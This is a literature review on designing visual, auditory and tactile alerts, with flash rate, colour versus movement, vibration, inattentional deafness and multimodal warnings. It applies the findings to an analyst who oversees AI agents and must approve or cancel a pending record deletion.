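Milburn and Mertens (1999) systematically varied the properties of a blink in *Optimizing Blink Parameters for Highlighting an Air Traffic Control Situation Display*. Thirty-six people searched a simulated radar display for one or two blinking blocks of text among 16. They had no other work, so the results show how easily people find a blink they are looking for, not how well a blink interrupts them.

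The depth of the blink made the largest difference. On average, participants finished 4.7 seconds sooner when the text lost half its brightness than when it lost a quarter. They were another 0.8 seconds faster when it lost three quarters, but only 0.05 seconds faster still when it went completely dark. A planned air traffic display, since abandoned, had used a dip of 20%, perhaps to limit distraction or keep the text readable. In an earlier study, Mertens and Milburn had found that a blink that faint attracted little or no attention.

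Participants made more errors and took longer at a blink rate of 1 Hz than at faster rates. With deep blinks, they averaged between 5.4 and 6.1 seconds at 2, 3 and 4 Hz, compared with 4.75 seconds when the display held only the targets. Milburn and Mertens recommend a rate of 2 to 4 Hz, a dip in brightness of at least 75%, and letters at least 0.15 inches (3.8 mm) tall. When the letters were 0.2 inches (5 mm) tall, a dip of 50% was enough.

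Flash rate probably matters more when people have to recognise the blink itself, which could explain why Milburn and Mertens found poor results at 1 Hz while Connors found no effect of rate. All of Milburn and Mertens's text was on the screen from the start and only the blink marked the targets, whereas each of Connors's lights was new when it came on. Thackray and Touchstone describe a study by Nesthus (1984) in which people found high-contrast symbols faster than symbols flashing at 1 Hz. Nesthus attributed this to the flashing symbols looking steady for up to half a second at that rate.

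This delay becomes a problem when an overseer only glances at a signal. Suppose a steady light in an agent's window means that the agent is working, and a flashing light means that it is waiting for a decision. When flashing, the light is repeatedly on for 0.8 seconds and off for 0.2, so its duty cycle (the share of each cycle that it is lit) is 80%. The overseer glances at it for 0.3 seconds.

The light will look steady if the whole glance falls within the lit part of the cycle. To do so, the glance must begin in the first 0.5 seconds of that part (0.8 − 0.3). Since the whole cycle lasts one second, half of all glances will show a steady light, and the analyst will conclude that the agent is still working. In general,

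chance of looking steady = (lit time − glance time) ÷ cycle time

or zero if the glance is longer than the lit time. Putting the dark time in place of the lit time gives the chance that the light looks switched off.

| Flash rate | Duty cycle | Looks steady | Looks off | Shows a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 80% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 Hz | 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 Hz | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
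| 2 Hz | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At 2 Hz with equal light and dark periods, each period lasts 0.25 seconds, so every 0.3-second glance includes a change. Milburn and Mertens found that a dark period of 0.1 seconds worked about as well as one lasting half the cycle, but their participants could look for as long as they liked. Equal periods are safer for short glances. It is safer still to convey the meaning in a second way, such as by also changing the word next to the light.

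Making an alert brighter speeds up responses only up to a point. Rea and Bullough had 26 people respond to a small yellow light that imitated a warning beacon 100 metres away on a road. In simulated daylight, response times stopped improving much once the beacon reached about 750 candela, a measure of the light it sends in one direction. In simulated night, glare did not make faint objects nearby much harder to see as long as the beacon stayed below about 2,000 candela. These values don't apply to a computer screen, but the pattern probably does. Participants kept rating brighter beacons as more visible even when the added brightness no longer sped up their responses much. A designer who asks users which alert is most visible may therefore choose one that is brighter than necessary.

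The arrangement of the lights can also help. In research on navigation lights for the US Coast Guard, Wagner and Laxar, in *Conspicuity of Aids to Navigation*, found that two horizontal bars flashing together stood out best from a background of steady lights.

Photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light can trigger seizures, limits how fast an alert may flash. *Warning Light Flash Frequency as a Method for Visual Communication to Drivers* (Skinner, LaPlumm and Bullough, 2021) reports that guidelines for vehicle warning lights specify 1 to 4 Hz because these rates do not affect drivers with the condition. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines for screens are stricter, allowing no more than three flashes in any second unless the flashing area is small or the flashes are faint. A rate of 2 Hz satisfies both rules and falls within the range that Milburn and Mertens recommend.

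A designer loses little by choosing 2 Hz over 4 Hz. Skinner and colleagues cite research in which people often judged 4 Hz to be more urgent than 1 Hz. In their own study, eight people watched flashing lights on a track and pressed a key when the lights began to move. They responded sooner to the 4 Hz lights at first, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end of 48 trials.

Flash rate can still convey meaning. In a related experiment, some participants had to work out which rate went with which direction of travel, and they predicted the direction correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer would take longer to tell two rates apart than to see that a light is flashing, so a rate code suits people who are already looking at the alert.

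### When flashing loses its advantage

Flashing stands out only if little else on the display is flashing. Crawford studied this in the 1960s, in *The perception of light signals*, for drivers, who have to pick out signals among many other lights. In the first experiment, people took about 0.8 seconds to respond to a signal with no other lights around it and nearly two seconds when there were 21 other lights. They responded fastest when the signal flashed and the other lights were steady. Other lights slowed people down more when they flashed than when they were steady, whether the signal itself was flashing or steady.

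Crawford pointed out that a flashing light may be important to one driver and irrelevant to others nearby. Software that runs several agents can create the same problem for a single analyst. If every agent flashes when it finishes a task, the analyst has to find the one that is about to delete customer records among several that can wait. Each added flash makes the others less useful, so a designer has good reason to reserve flashing for alerts that need an immediate answer.

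Flashing also makes text harder to read. If text goes completely dark for half of every cycle, the analyst can read it only half the time, and people may still not notice small text that blinks, as when they missed the blinking label in the radar experiment. Milburn and Mertens's results suggest two compromises, which are to dim the text by 75%, so that it may remain faintly visible throughout, or to turn it off for 0.1 seconds twice a second, so that it is fully lit 80% of the time. A designer can avoid the problem by flashing a symbol or border next to the text instead of the text itself.

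Once the overseer has found the alert, further flashing has no benefit and may slow them down, much as high-contrast frames slowed participants' answers in Einhäuser and colleagues' experiments. Thackray and Touchstone recommend that controllers touch the flashing target on the screen, which would stop the flashing and confirm that they had located it. Stopping the flashing would also help with the next alert, because an old alert that keeps flashing becomes one of the irrelevant lights that slow people down.

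In the analyst's case, clicking the deletion notice could stop the flashing but leave a steady highlight until they allow or cancel the deletion. If the click removed the notice, an analyst who wanted to finish a sentence first might forget about it and miss the deadline.

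## Colour and movement at the edge of vision

If the deletion notice stops flashing but stays highlighted, the highlight probably relies on colour. People can use colour to sort and find things they are already looking for, but a colour change far from where they are looking often doesn't draw their attention. Movement draws attention more reliably, as long as little else on the screen is moving.

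### What colour does well and badly

An analyst who knows that red means "waiting for a decision" and grey means "working" can check three agents without reading any text. But Bartram, Ware and Calvert (2003), in *Moticons*, cite guidelines that recommend no more than eight colours.

Colour also helps people who are already searching. People detect an item faster when it matches the known colour of their target, according to research cited in *Avoidance of capture by motion onset* (Nair, Ma and Abrams, 2026). Thackray and Touchstone's participants found red triangles sooner than green ones on the radar display.

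Colour vision is weaker at 30 degrees from the point of gaze. Even close to that point, a change of colour captures attention only under certain conditions, and an analyst writing a report isn't looking for anything red.

Von Mühlenen and Conci (2016) examined these conditions in *The role of unique color changes and singletons in attention capture*, using figure eights like those Yantis and Jonides used. Participants searched for an H or a U among three, five or seven letters, about 5 degrees from the centre of the screen. The letters started as grey figure eights, and one turned red 150 milliseconds before they all became letters. The red had the same luminance as the grey, and its location did not predict where the H or U would be.

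Each extra letter added 31 milliseconds to the search when the target had stayed grey, but only 14 milliseconds when the target was the item that had turned red, so the change had drawn attention to that item. A single colour change had a similar effect when the items already had different colours. But when every item changed colour at once and one ended up in a unique colour, that item had no reliable advantage. The change itself seems to capture attention, but only if nothing else changes at the same time.

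Colour changes capture attention less with practice. Von Mühlenen and Conci reanalysed four experiments with 46 participants and found that both colour changes and new objects captured attention in the first 90 trials, but only new objects did after that. A status light that turns red in a window of scrolling text is therefore likely to be a weak alert, particularly for an overseer who has seen it turn red many times.

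### A moving bar during typing

*Moving Icons as a Human Interrupt* (Ware, Bonner and colleagues, 1992) tested whether a small movement could interrupt people doing office work. Thirteen adults typed out a document on a computer. A small vertical bar appeared on each side of the screen above the text, and occasionally the top edge of one bar began to move smoothly up and down. The participants' main task was typing, but they also had to press the Escape key when they noticed the movement.

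The speed of the edge had a large effect on response times:

| Speed | Median response | 90% of responses within | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm/s | 5.0 s | 16.1 s | 40.3 s |
| 6 mm/s | 4.2 s | 12.3 s | 29.3 s |
| 12 mm/s | 2.9 s | 8.9 s | 16.5 s |
| 24 mm/s | 2.5 s | 8.9 s | 17.8 s |
| 48 mm/s | 1.7 s | 4.4 s | 11.9 s |

The distance the edge moved (its amplitude) was 4.5, 9 or 18 mm and had no measurable effect. At a given speed, an edge that moves a shorter distance reverses more often. At 48 mm per second, it reversed about 11 times a second over the shortest distance and fewer than three times over the longest. Speed therefore seems to matter more than either distance or the frequency of reversals. This helps designers, because a fast movement can fit into a very small space.

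The difference matters most for an overseer with a deadline, such as the analyst with only ten seconds. A quarter of responses took longer than 11 seconds at the slowest speed, while 90% came within 4.4 seconds at the fastest.

The bar kept moving until participants responded, so the experiment could not measure misses. Some of the long delays may have been deliberate, because the experienced typists tended to finish a sentence before responding. The display was only 20.5 cm wide, which kept the bars fairly close to the typing. Ware and colleagues did not test any other kind of signal.

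### Colour, shape and movement compared

Bartram, Ware and Calvert compared movement with colour and shape over a much wider area. They first described the work in *Moving Icons* (2001), then in more detail in *Moticons*.

Twelve students edited a table of digits in a small window at one side of a projection screen 116 cm wide, replacing every 0 with a 1. The rest of the screen held 15 icons, each about one degree across. In four trials out of five, one icon changed for five seconds, and the students had to press a key when they noticed. The changing icon was either near the editing window (7 to 20 degrees from its centre) or far from it (40 to 52 degrees). The 2001 paper gives the whole range as 8 to 39 degrees, but icons near the opposite edge of a screen that size would be more than 50 degrees from the window.

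In one test, all the icons were black, and an icon changed to red or green. In the other, all the icons were circles in various colours, and an icon changed to an X or a flag. Both tests also included trials in which an icon moved up and down about three times a second, by its own height or half of it.

| Change | Missed, near | Missed, far | Detection time, near | Detection time, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
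| Colour | 5.5% | 24% | 2.3 s | 4.6 s |
| Shape | 4% | about 20% | 2.0 s | 4.4 s |
| Movement | under 2% | under 2% | about 1 s | 1 to 1.8 s |

Near the window, the students took about a second longer to notice a change of colour or shape than a movement, and they missed a few more. Far from the window, they missed a fifth to a quarter of the colour and shape changes but almost none of the movements. They took close to five seconds on average to notice a far colour change, and each change lasted only five seconds, so they may often have come across the new colour while looking around rather than having their attention drawn to it.

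The size of the movement mattered only in the far positions of the shape test, where students took 1.8 seconds to notice the smaller movement and about one second to notice the larger. Both movements had the same frequency, so the smaller one was also slower, and the delay fits Ware and colleagues' finding about speed. It is unclear why the colour test did not show the same delay.

Real screens mix many colours and shapes. In a second experiment, Bartram and colleagues had 12 students do the same editing task among icons that varied in both, and then point to the icon that had changed. This time, the students noticed movement clearly better than changes in colour or shape, even near the window. They had trouble noticing when an icon turned green among the six other colours, even though no other icon was green.

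*Moticons* reports error rates of almost 50% for colour changes in the near positions and over 60% for those in the far ones. It describes these as errors in pointing to the correct icon, but its graph of pointing errors stops at 25%, so the figures may instead be the share of colour changes that the students failed to notice.

The second experiment also included icons that grew to twice their size and shrank again. The students noticed these as reliably as icons that moved up and down. It made no difference whether the icon returned to its starting point smoothly or in a single jump.

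### Which movements people found most distracting

In a third experiment, Bartram and colleagues tested how distracting people find different movements. Fourteen students studied a text or played solitaire or Tetris in the middle of a 21-inch monitor, with 32 icons around the edge. About every 30 seconds, one icon blinked, moved up and jumped back, grew and snapped back, or travelled right across the screen. The movement lasted ten seconds and was either slow (about 1 Hz) or fast (about 2 Hz). After each session of four and a half minutes, the students watched the movements again and rated how distracting each one was.

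Participants rated travelling icons as by far the most distracting, followed by growing icons, icons that moved up and down, and blinking icons. The type of movement affected the ratings much more than its frequency did. Bartram and colleagues suggest that travelling icons are distracting because people track them as well as detect them, and that growing icons have an effect similar to a sudden onset.

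The slow blink was the least distracting but the easiest to miss. Even in the worst case, the students noticed it 89% of the time and took less than three seconds on average. Bartram and colleagues recommend slow up-and-down movement as a compromise, because people noticed it quickly and rated it among the least distracting.

The students noticed icons fastest while studying the text and slowest while playing solitaire. Bartram and colleagues had expected Tetris to be the most absorbing task, since it doesn't wait for the player. They suggest that solitaire took more attention because players have to plan several moves ahead. An overseer doing careful analysis may therefore be harder to interrupt than one doing fast, reactive work.

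The ratings are weaker evidence than the detection results. The students gave them while watching replays, when they had no other task. The researchers also did not measure how well the students had read or played. The icons kept moving after the students responded, and an alert that stopped moving at that point, like Ware and colleagues' bar, might have seemed less distracting.

### Combining colour, shape and movement

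In *Peripheral Popout* (2017), Gutwin, Cockburn and Coveney found that people could pick out even slight movement at wide angles, while their accuracy for colour and shape fell quickly with distance from the centre of vision. In *Peripheral notifications in large displays* (2019), Mairena, Gutwin and Cockburn tested whether combining features, such as movement and colour, makes an alert more noticeable. They found that a combination was about as noticeable as the better of its features alone.

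Mairena's thesis *Peripheral Notifications* (2019) gives the details of the same experiments. In the first, 21 students looked at a cross in the middle of three monitors. About a hundred blue objects appeared for 240 milliseconds, and the students' only task was to report whether one of them was different. The odd one could be up to 62 degrees from the cross, and the objects disappeared too soon for the students to look for it.

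Averaged over all angles and strengths, the students detected the odd object 76% of the time when it moved, 34% when it had a different colour and 18% when it had a different shape. They detected an object that differed in both colour and shape 33% of the time, no better than for colour alone. Even the slightest movement, of about a millimetre, was easier to detect than much stronger differences in colour or shape.

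The combinations that included movement are harder to interpret because Mairena used only weak movement in them. With stronger movement, people might have detected nearly everything. The students detected objects that combined weak movement with a colour difference 67% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the objects also differed in shape, so an extra feature may make an alert slightly harder to notice. Colour can still show the analyst what kind of alert a moving icon represents, but it is unlikely to make them notice the icon sooner.

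### Moving alerts on a moving background

In Mairena's second experiment, 20 other students played Snake, steering a growing line across the three monitors to eat apples while obstacles drifted down the screens. During the game, an object that was either moving or a different colour appeared for 240 milliseconds, and the students had one second to press a key.

The students detected moving and coloured objects about equally often (64% and 63%), so movement no longer had an advantage. They also scored lower in the game while moving objects were appearing than while coloured ones were. Yet they rated the moving objects as slightly less distracting, at 3.1 out of 7 compared with 3.5. Ratings like those that Bartram and colleagues collected may therefore be a poor guide to how much an alert disrupts people's work.

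The movement in the game probably made the moving objects harder to notice, but Mairena did not test a game without movement. The game's movement also would not explain why detection of colour rose from 34% in the first experiment to 63% in the second. One possibility is that some objects appeared closer to the students' gaze than intended. Mairena inferred where they were looking from the position of the snake's head, and could confirm from webcams that they were facing the right monitor in only 69% of trials.

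In Bartram and colleagues' Tetris task, students missed more of the icons that blinked, moved up and down or travelled than of those that grew, perhaps because the movement of the falling blocks interfered. A change of size might therefore work better where other things on the screen are moving, but the evidence comes from 14 people and the differences were fairly small.

### When people can ignore movement

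In the experiments on moving icons, people knew they had to respond to movement. Nair and colleagues tested whether people can ignore movement they know is irrelevant. They studied motion onset, which is when a still object begins to move.

In the first experiment, 24 students searched six shapes for the odd one out, which was either a diamond among hexagons or a hexagon among diamonds. In half the trials, one of the other shapes began to rotate as the search started. The students knew that the rotating shape was never the target, but it still increased their search time from 998 to 1,057 milliseconds and slightly reduced their accuracy.

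In the second experiment, 24 other students always searched for a circle among four different shapes. A rotating shape now had no reliable effect: the average time was 560 milliseconds with one and 557 without. A third experiment repeated this result and added trials in which letters flashed on the shapes. The students reported 44% of the letters on rotating shapes and 47% of the letters on still shapes that were not the target. The difference was not reliable, which suggests that the movement had not drawn extra attention.

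Movement therefore captured attention when people were looking for anything unusual, but not when they knew exactly what they were looking for. The search for anything unusual also had more shapes and took almost twice as long, which gave the movement more time to interfere.

In some experiments that Nair and colleagues review, people paid less attention to an item in a distracting colour than to ordinary items, and searched faster when it was present. For this to happen, they usually had to know the colour in advance. Nair and colleagues found no such benefit for movement, possibly because it takes time to tell a moving object from a still one. They also acknowledge that the students may have become used to the rotation, since it appeared in half the trials.

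An analyst absorbed in a sentence has a specific goal, like the students searching for a circle. But the analyst knows that a moving notice could matter, while the students had been told that the movement never would. The shapes in these experiments were also only 2 or 3 degrees from the centre of gaze. The results therefore don't contradict the evidence that movement works as an alert far from the gaze. They suggest that overseers could learn to ignore a movement that never matters, such as a spinning icon that only shows an agent is working.

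The way an object moves can also affect whether it captures attention. Von Mühlenen and Conci describe experiments in which jerky movement, updated 15 times a second, captured attention when it began at the same moment as other changes on the screen, but smooth movement did not. Bartram and colleagues found no difference between smooth and jumpy movement, but their moving icons were among still ones, and the students taking part were expecting a signal.

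Continuous movement seems to be a weaker signal than motion onset. Abrams and Christ, whose work Nair and colleagues build on, showed that people found a target faster when it had just begun to move than when it had been moving since it appeared. Continuous movement can also be more disruptive than occasional movement. In a study by Maglio and Campbell that Bartram and colleagues cite, banners that scrolled all the time interfered with editing more than those that scrolled occasionally, and people were no more aware of the banners' content.

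The moving-icon experiments cannot separate the effect of starting to move from the effect of continuing to move, because every icon started from rest and then kept moving. Ware and colleagues' bar also changed size as its top edge moved. The safest design therefore keeps the alert still until it is needed.

### Which signal works where

The ranking of these signals depends on the distance from the overseer's gaze and on what else is on the screen:

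| Distance from gaze | Background | Most to least noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 20 degrees | Still icons, all one colour or all one shape | Movement, then colour and shape (small difference in misses) |
| 40 to 52 degrees | Still icons, all one colour or all one shape | Movement, then colour and shape (large difference in misses) |
| 7 to 20 and 40 to 52 degrees | Still icons in many colours and shapes | Movement and change of size, then colour and shape |
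| Edge of a 21-inch monitor | Falling blocks | Change of size, then other movement (tentative) |
| Up to about 62 degrees | Drifting objects | Movement and colour about equal |

The analyst's notice is 30 degrees away, between the near and far positions that Bartram and colleagues tested. On a still screen, the analyst would probably miss between 5% and 24% of colour changes there, but few movements. Text scrolling in the agent's window could remove movement's advantage over colour. A designer could keep that advantage by placing the alert on a still strip outside the scrolling text. A small bar on the strip would move quickly over a few millimetres, and its colour would show which kind of decision the agent needs.

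Whether a person notices an alert also depends on what they are doing at the time. Cheng and Lindlbauer (2025), in *Sensing Noticeability in Ambient Information Environments*, studied this with 12 people who did their own work in an office for about eight hours each. Every five to ten minutes, an information panel projected at the edge of their vision changed in opacity for ten seconds, and they then reported whether they had noticed. A model based on their gaze and their own ratings of how engaged they were ranked a noticed change above a missed one 81% of the time, or 76% without the engagement ratings.

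Cheng and Lindlbauer suggest that a system could use such predictions to start with a faint signal and strengthen it only if the person seems to have missed it. The analyst's bar might move slowly at first, then speed up after a few seconds if the analyst has not looked. But having only a minute to cancel the deletion would leave little time for the faint signal.

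## Sound, vibration and combined signals

A moving bar on a screen works only while the screen is in view. If the analyst turns to a colleague or looks down at a printed page, they won't see any flash, colour or movement, but they can still hear a sound or feel a vibration.

### What a sound or vibration leaves out

Auditory signals reach the brain about 30 to 50 milliseconds earlier than visual ones, according to Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals*. But people don't always respond faster to sound. In *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones*, 17 people took an average of 337 milliseconds to respond to a vibration, 443 to a light and 597 to a sound. The times for sound varied so widely that a few very slow responses may have raised the average. Differences of this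 size matter when a driver is about to crash, but they hardly matter when an analyst has a minute to act.

The greater weakness of a plain beep is that it leaves the analyst to work out which of the three agents needs them, and why. People judge a sound's direction partly from tiny differences in loudness and arrival time between their ears. They do this better with sounds that contain many frequencies than with a pure tone, which contains only one. A laptop's speakers also sit close together, so a chime from them can't reliably direct the analyst to a window on another screen. A vibrating wristband doesn't indicate any direction outside the body. A designer can solve this by making a mark appear on the correct window when the sound starts, so that the analyst looks up and finds the mark.

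Speech can name the agent and the problem, but it takes a second or two to hear and is hard to follow during a call. Coded patterns are quicker. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, gave 30 people patterns of vibration, or of light at the edge of vision, that indicated the type, importance and expected length of a waiting task. People could use this information to decide whether to switch tasks. Most of their wrong decisions came from misreading the pattern.

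### Vibration compared with a visual label

Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, tested whether a vibration on the wrist would help pilots notice the automatic mode changes that they often miss. They divided 21 flight instructors in a flight simulator into three groups, which received visual cues, a vibration, or both when the automation changed.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the visual group noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of change, pilots with the vibrating device responded in about two seconds, compared with five for the visual group. For most others, they were about one second faster. The vibration and the pilots' visual tasks did not interfere with each other.

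Each group had only seven pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The visual cues were the kind already used in cockpits, which pilots have to look at directly. In a later study, Nikolic and Sarter found that signals designed for peripheral vision worked much better than these, though perhaps not as well as vibration. Pilots also sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using to work the controls. Typing keeps an analyst's wrists busy, so a wristband might be least reliable when the analyst is absorbed in writing.

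Larger collections of studies support using sound and touch for interruptions. *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011) pooled 29 studies in which a second task interrupted people steering a simulated vehicle. People did better on the second task when it was presented by sound rather than by sight, but their steering generally did not benefit.

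Lu, Wickens and colleagues (2013) extended this work to touch with three meta-analyses covering 68 studies. People responded faster to touch than to sound when the message was not urgent. They were more accurate with touch when the signal was simple, and with sound when it was complex. A vibration therefore suits a message such as "look at your agents", and a spoken alert is better for explaining what is wrong.

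In another meta-analysis, adding vibration to visual feedback had a small to medium benefit overall (*g* = 0.38). Here *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The benefit was larger for reaction time (*g* = 0.63) and when workload was high (*g* = 0.84). The pooled studies covered feedback on many kinds of task, so these values may not hold for rare alerts.

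### Alarms that pilots do not hear

People can fail to hear a clearly audible alarm when their attention is on something else. Researchers call this inattentional deafness, the counterpart of inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais and colleagues, 2014), 28 pilots made two simulated landings, and an alarm signalled a landing gear problem during both. One landing was calm, but in the other the pilots also had to cope with windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind.

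Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014) reports that all 28 pilots noticed the alarm during a calm landing, but in windshear 11 of them (39.3%) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. Some tried to land with the wheels still up. Poor hearing can't explain these failures, since the same pilots noticed the alarm in calm conditions. It is harder to rule out that some heard the alarm and then forgot it while fighting the wind.

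Only three of the pilots who had already heard the alarm in the calm landing missed it in the windshear. Université Laval reports that 79% of pilots noticed the alarm when the windshear landing came second, but only 36% when it came first. The 36% figure doesn't quite fit the total of 11 misses. If half the pilots flew in each order, eight of the 14 who met the windshear first must have missed the alarm, so 43% noticed it. Either figure suggests that overseers should hear an important alert in quiet conditions before they need it.

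*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes two other explanations for unanswered alarms. Pilots may distrust an alarm that is often false, or the noise may stress them so much that they try to silence the alarm before working out what it means. Neither explains the simulator result well, because pilots responded to the same alarm when they were less busy.

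Whether people notice a sound depends on the number of different sounds as well as on their workload. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated flying task while listening for one target tone. With no mental load, they missed 0.5% of targets when the target was the only tone, 1.1% when there were two different tones and 24% when there were three. With three tones and a high mental load, they missed 69%. Giving each agent several sounds of its own could therefore make every sound harder to notice.

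The share of alarms that people miss varies widely between experiments. In *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness*, twenty people guiding simulated aircraft failed to report 29% of alarms. In *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, which used a similar simulation, participants missed 4.6%. Participants in both experiments expected the sounds and knew they had to report them.

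Researchers also disagree about which kinds of load cause the deafness. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy perceptual task, but only seven did during a harder one. Murphy and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments on hearing. A designer therefore can't assume that an overseer will notice a sound just because the work is visual, or will miss it whenever the work is hard.

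Dehais's group in Toulouse has worked on breaking the pilot's concentration instead of making the alarm louder. One of its methods briefly hides the instruments the pilot is staring at. Changing the alarm's sound may also help. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tests people under high mental workload with alarms that sound harsh because their loudness changes very rapidly.

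### Using two senses at once

US aviation rules require cockpit warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses. A pilot who misses one signal may still notice the other. People also tend to respond faster to two signals that arrive together than to either alone.

Maier, Hellbrück and Sacher, in *A Visuohaptic Collision Warning Approach for High-Priority Braking Scenarios*, measured this second benefit on a test track. Eighty people drove at 60 km/h behind a towed dummy car, believing the experiment was about distraction. The dummy car braked hard while they were looking away from the road. Two seconds before they would have hit it, the drivers received one or two of three warnings: a red light strip below the windscreen, a tone, or a short pulse of their own car's brakes.

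| Warning | Mean time to brake |
|---|---|
| Tone | 946 ms |
| Light | 912 ms |
| Brake pulse | 764 ms |
| Tone and light | 629 ms |
| Tone and brake pulse | 586 ms |
| Light and brake pulse | 490 ms |

Drivers braked 135 milliseconds sooner with even the slowest pair than with the fastest single warning, although different people tested the pairs and the single warnings. For every pair, drivers braked later when the second signal came 300 or 600 milliseconds after the first than when both came together. The brake pulse also has an advantage that few other alerts share, because it starts to slow the car, as the driver needs to do. A vibration on the analyst's wrist doesn't indicate whether to cancel the deletion.

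Peng and colleagues tested how much of the benefit remains under a high visual load. Young pilots reported whether a red circle had appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the circle appeared, a tone, a small black rectangle or both came on the same side or the opposite side. In the high-load experiment, the pilots also had to watch for digits in a rapid stream of letters.

| Signal | Response time, low load | Response time, high load |
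|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 253 ms | 272 ms |
| Tone | 224 ms | 265 ms |
| Both together | 217 ms | 244 ms |

Pilots responded faster after the pair than after the tone alone, and the gap grew from 7 milliseconds under low load to 21 under high load. Under low load, they were also 10 milliseconds faster when the pair came from the same side as the circle. This difference disappeared under high load, which suggests that the pair no longer drew attention to its own side. The tone alone still gave a same-side advantage of 8 milliseconds under high load. Earlier experiments by Santangelo and colleagues had found the reverse, that only combined signals directed attention under high load. A combined signal may therefore still alert a busy overseer, but a designer shouldn't rely on it to show them where to look.

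Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, compared more combinations in a task closer to supervision. Twenty-two students worked through a simulated take-off, following a list of routine steps. One alarm occurred in each run, at one of four levels of workload, and they had eight seconds to press the right key. The visual alarm flashed, the sound was a spoken warning, and the vibration was on the wrist. Adding up the four workloads gives 88 alarms of each type:

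| Alarm | Missed | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 18 | 67 |
| Sound | 2 | 83 |
| Visual and sound | 2 | 85 |
| Visual and vibration | 2 | 84 |
| Sound and vibration | 0 | 87 |
| All three | 0 | 85 |

In the study by Cun and colleagues, adding either sound or vibration to the visual alarm prevented most of the misses, but once there was a spoken warning, further signals made little difference. The miss counts therefore support a more modest conclusion than their recommendation to use all three signals, which they make partly because participants responded fastest to all three at one of the workloads.

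Sixteen of the 18 visual misses also came at a single workload level, in a quiet moment just after participants had finished a routine step. Cun and colleagues suggest that participants had relaxed. Participants missed no visual alarms at the two highest workloads, whereas inattentional blindness would produce the opposite pattern. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but overseers of AI agents have many such quiet moments.

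Sound and touch cues may also help in different ways. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for a target. Touch cues improved their speed the most, sound cues improved their accuracy the most, and using both together gave both benefits.

### Requests to take back control of a car

When a partly automated car reaches a situation it can't handle, it has to ask the driver, who may be reading or watching a film, to take over. This takeover request is closer to the analyst's notice than a collision warning is, because the driver has to stop doing something else and work out what is happening before acting.

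Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Drivers took over sooner after a request by sound or vibration than after a visual request or none at all. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Much of this evidence comes from comparing different studies, which also varied in how urgent the situation was, so we can't tell from it exactly how much time a sound saves.

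Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) also tried to convey direction. In a driving simulator, when a stationary vehicle blocked their lane, 24 people received requests by sound, by vibration in the seat, or by both. The signal came from the left, the right or both sides, but the researchers did not explain what the side meant. People touched the steering wheel sooner with the combined signal than with vibration alone. Most of them passed the vehicle on the left, whichever side the signal came from. Overseers probably need to learn a directional code before it can guide them.

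A fast first response also doesn't guarantee a fast takeover. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took from about 2 to almost 26 seconds to take over. The analyst has a minute, but a design based on the average overseer would still leave the slowest with much less time to judge the deletion.

### Urgency and annoyance

People hear some sounds as more urgent than others, even before they know what the sounds mean. Faster pulses, higher pitch and greater loudness all increase perceived urgency. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) measured how strongly, and described the relationship as

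perceived urgency = *k* × (size of the property)^*m*

where *k* is a constant and *m* shows how quickly urgency rises. They found that *m* was 1.35 for the speed of the pulses and 0.38 for pitch. Doubling the speed therefore makes a sound seem about 2.5 times as urgent, while doubling the pitch makes it seem only 1.3 times as urgent. To double the urgency, a designer could make the pulses 1.7 times as fast or raise the pitch about sixfold. Speed is clearly the more practical choice.

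Alerts with shorter sounds and gaps can also produce faster responses. *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* describes a test of cockpit alerts on 30 people. They responded sooner when both the sounds and the gaps between them were shorter, though each further reduction helped less. They also responded sooner to an urgent voice than to a flat one. Louder tones sped up answers in Einhäuser and colleagues' experiments too, but designers have little control over loudness when users set their own volume.

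Sounds that seem more urgent also tend to seem more annoying, as Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007) found when they asked people to rate sounds for use in cars. Urgency mattered more when people judged whether a sound suited a collision warning, and annoyance mattered more when they judged whether it suited an email alert. Similarly, the analyst might accept a rapid, insistent sound for a deletion with a one-minute deadline but switch off the same sound if it announced every finished task. If both events share one volume control, switching off the sound for finished tasks also silences the deletion alert.

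### Masking and the sounds of hospital alarms

One sound masks another when it makes the other harder or impossible to hear. Masking is strongest when the sounds have similar frequencies, because they stimulate the same part of the inner ear. Low sounds also mask high sounds more than high sounds mask low ones. Unlike inattentional deafness, masking can prevent a listener from hearing an alarm even when they give it their full attention.

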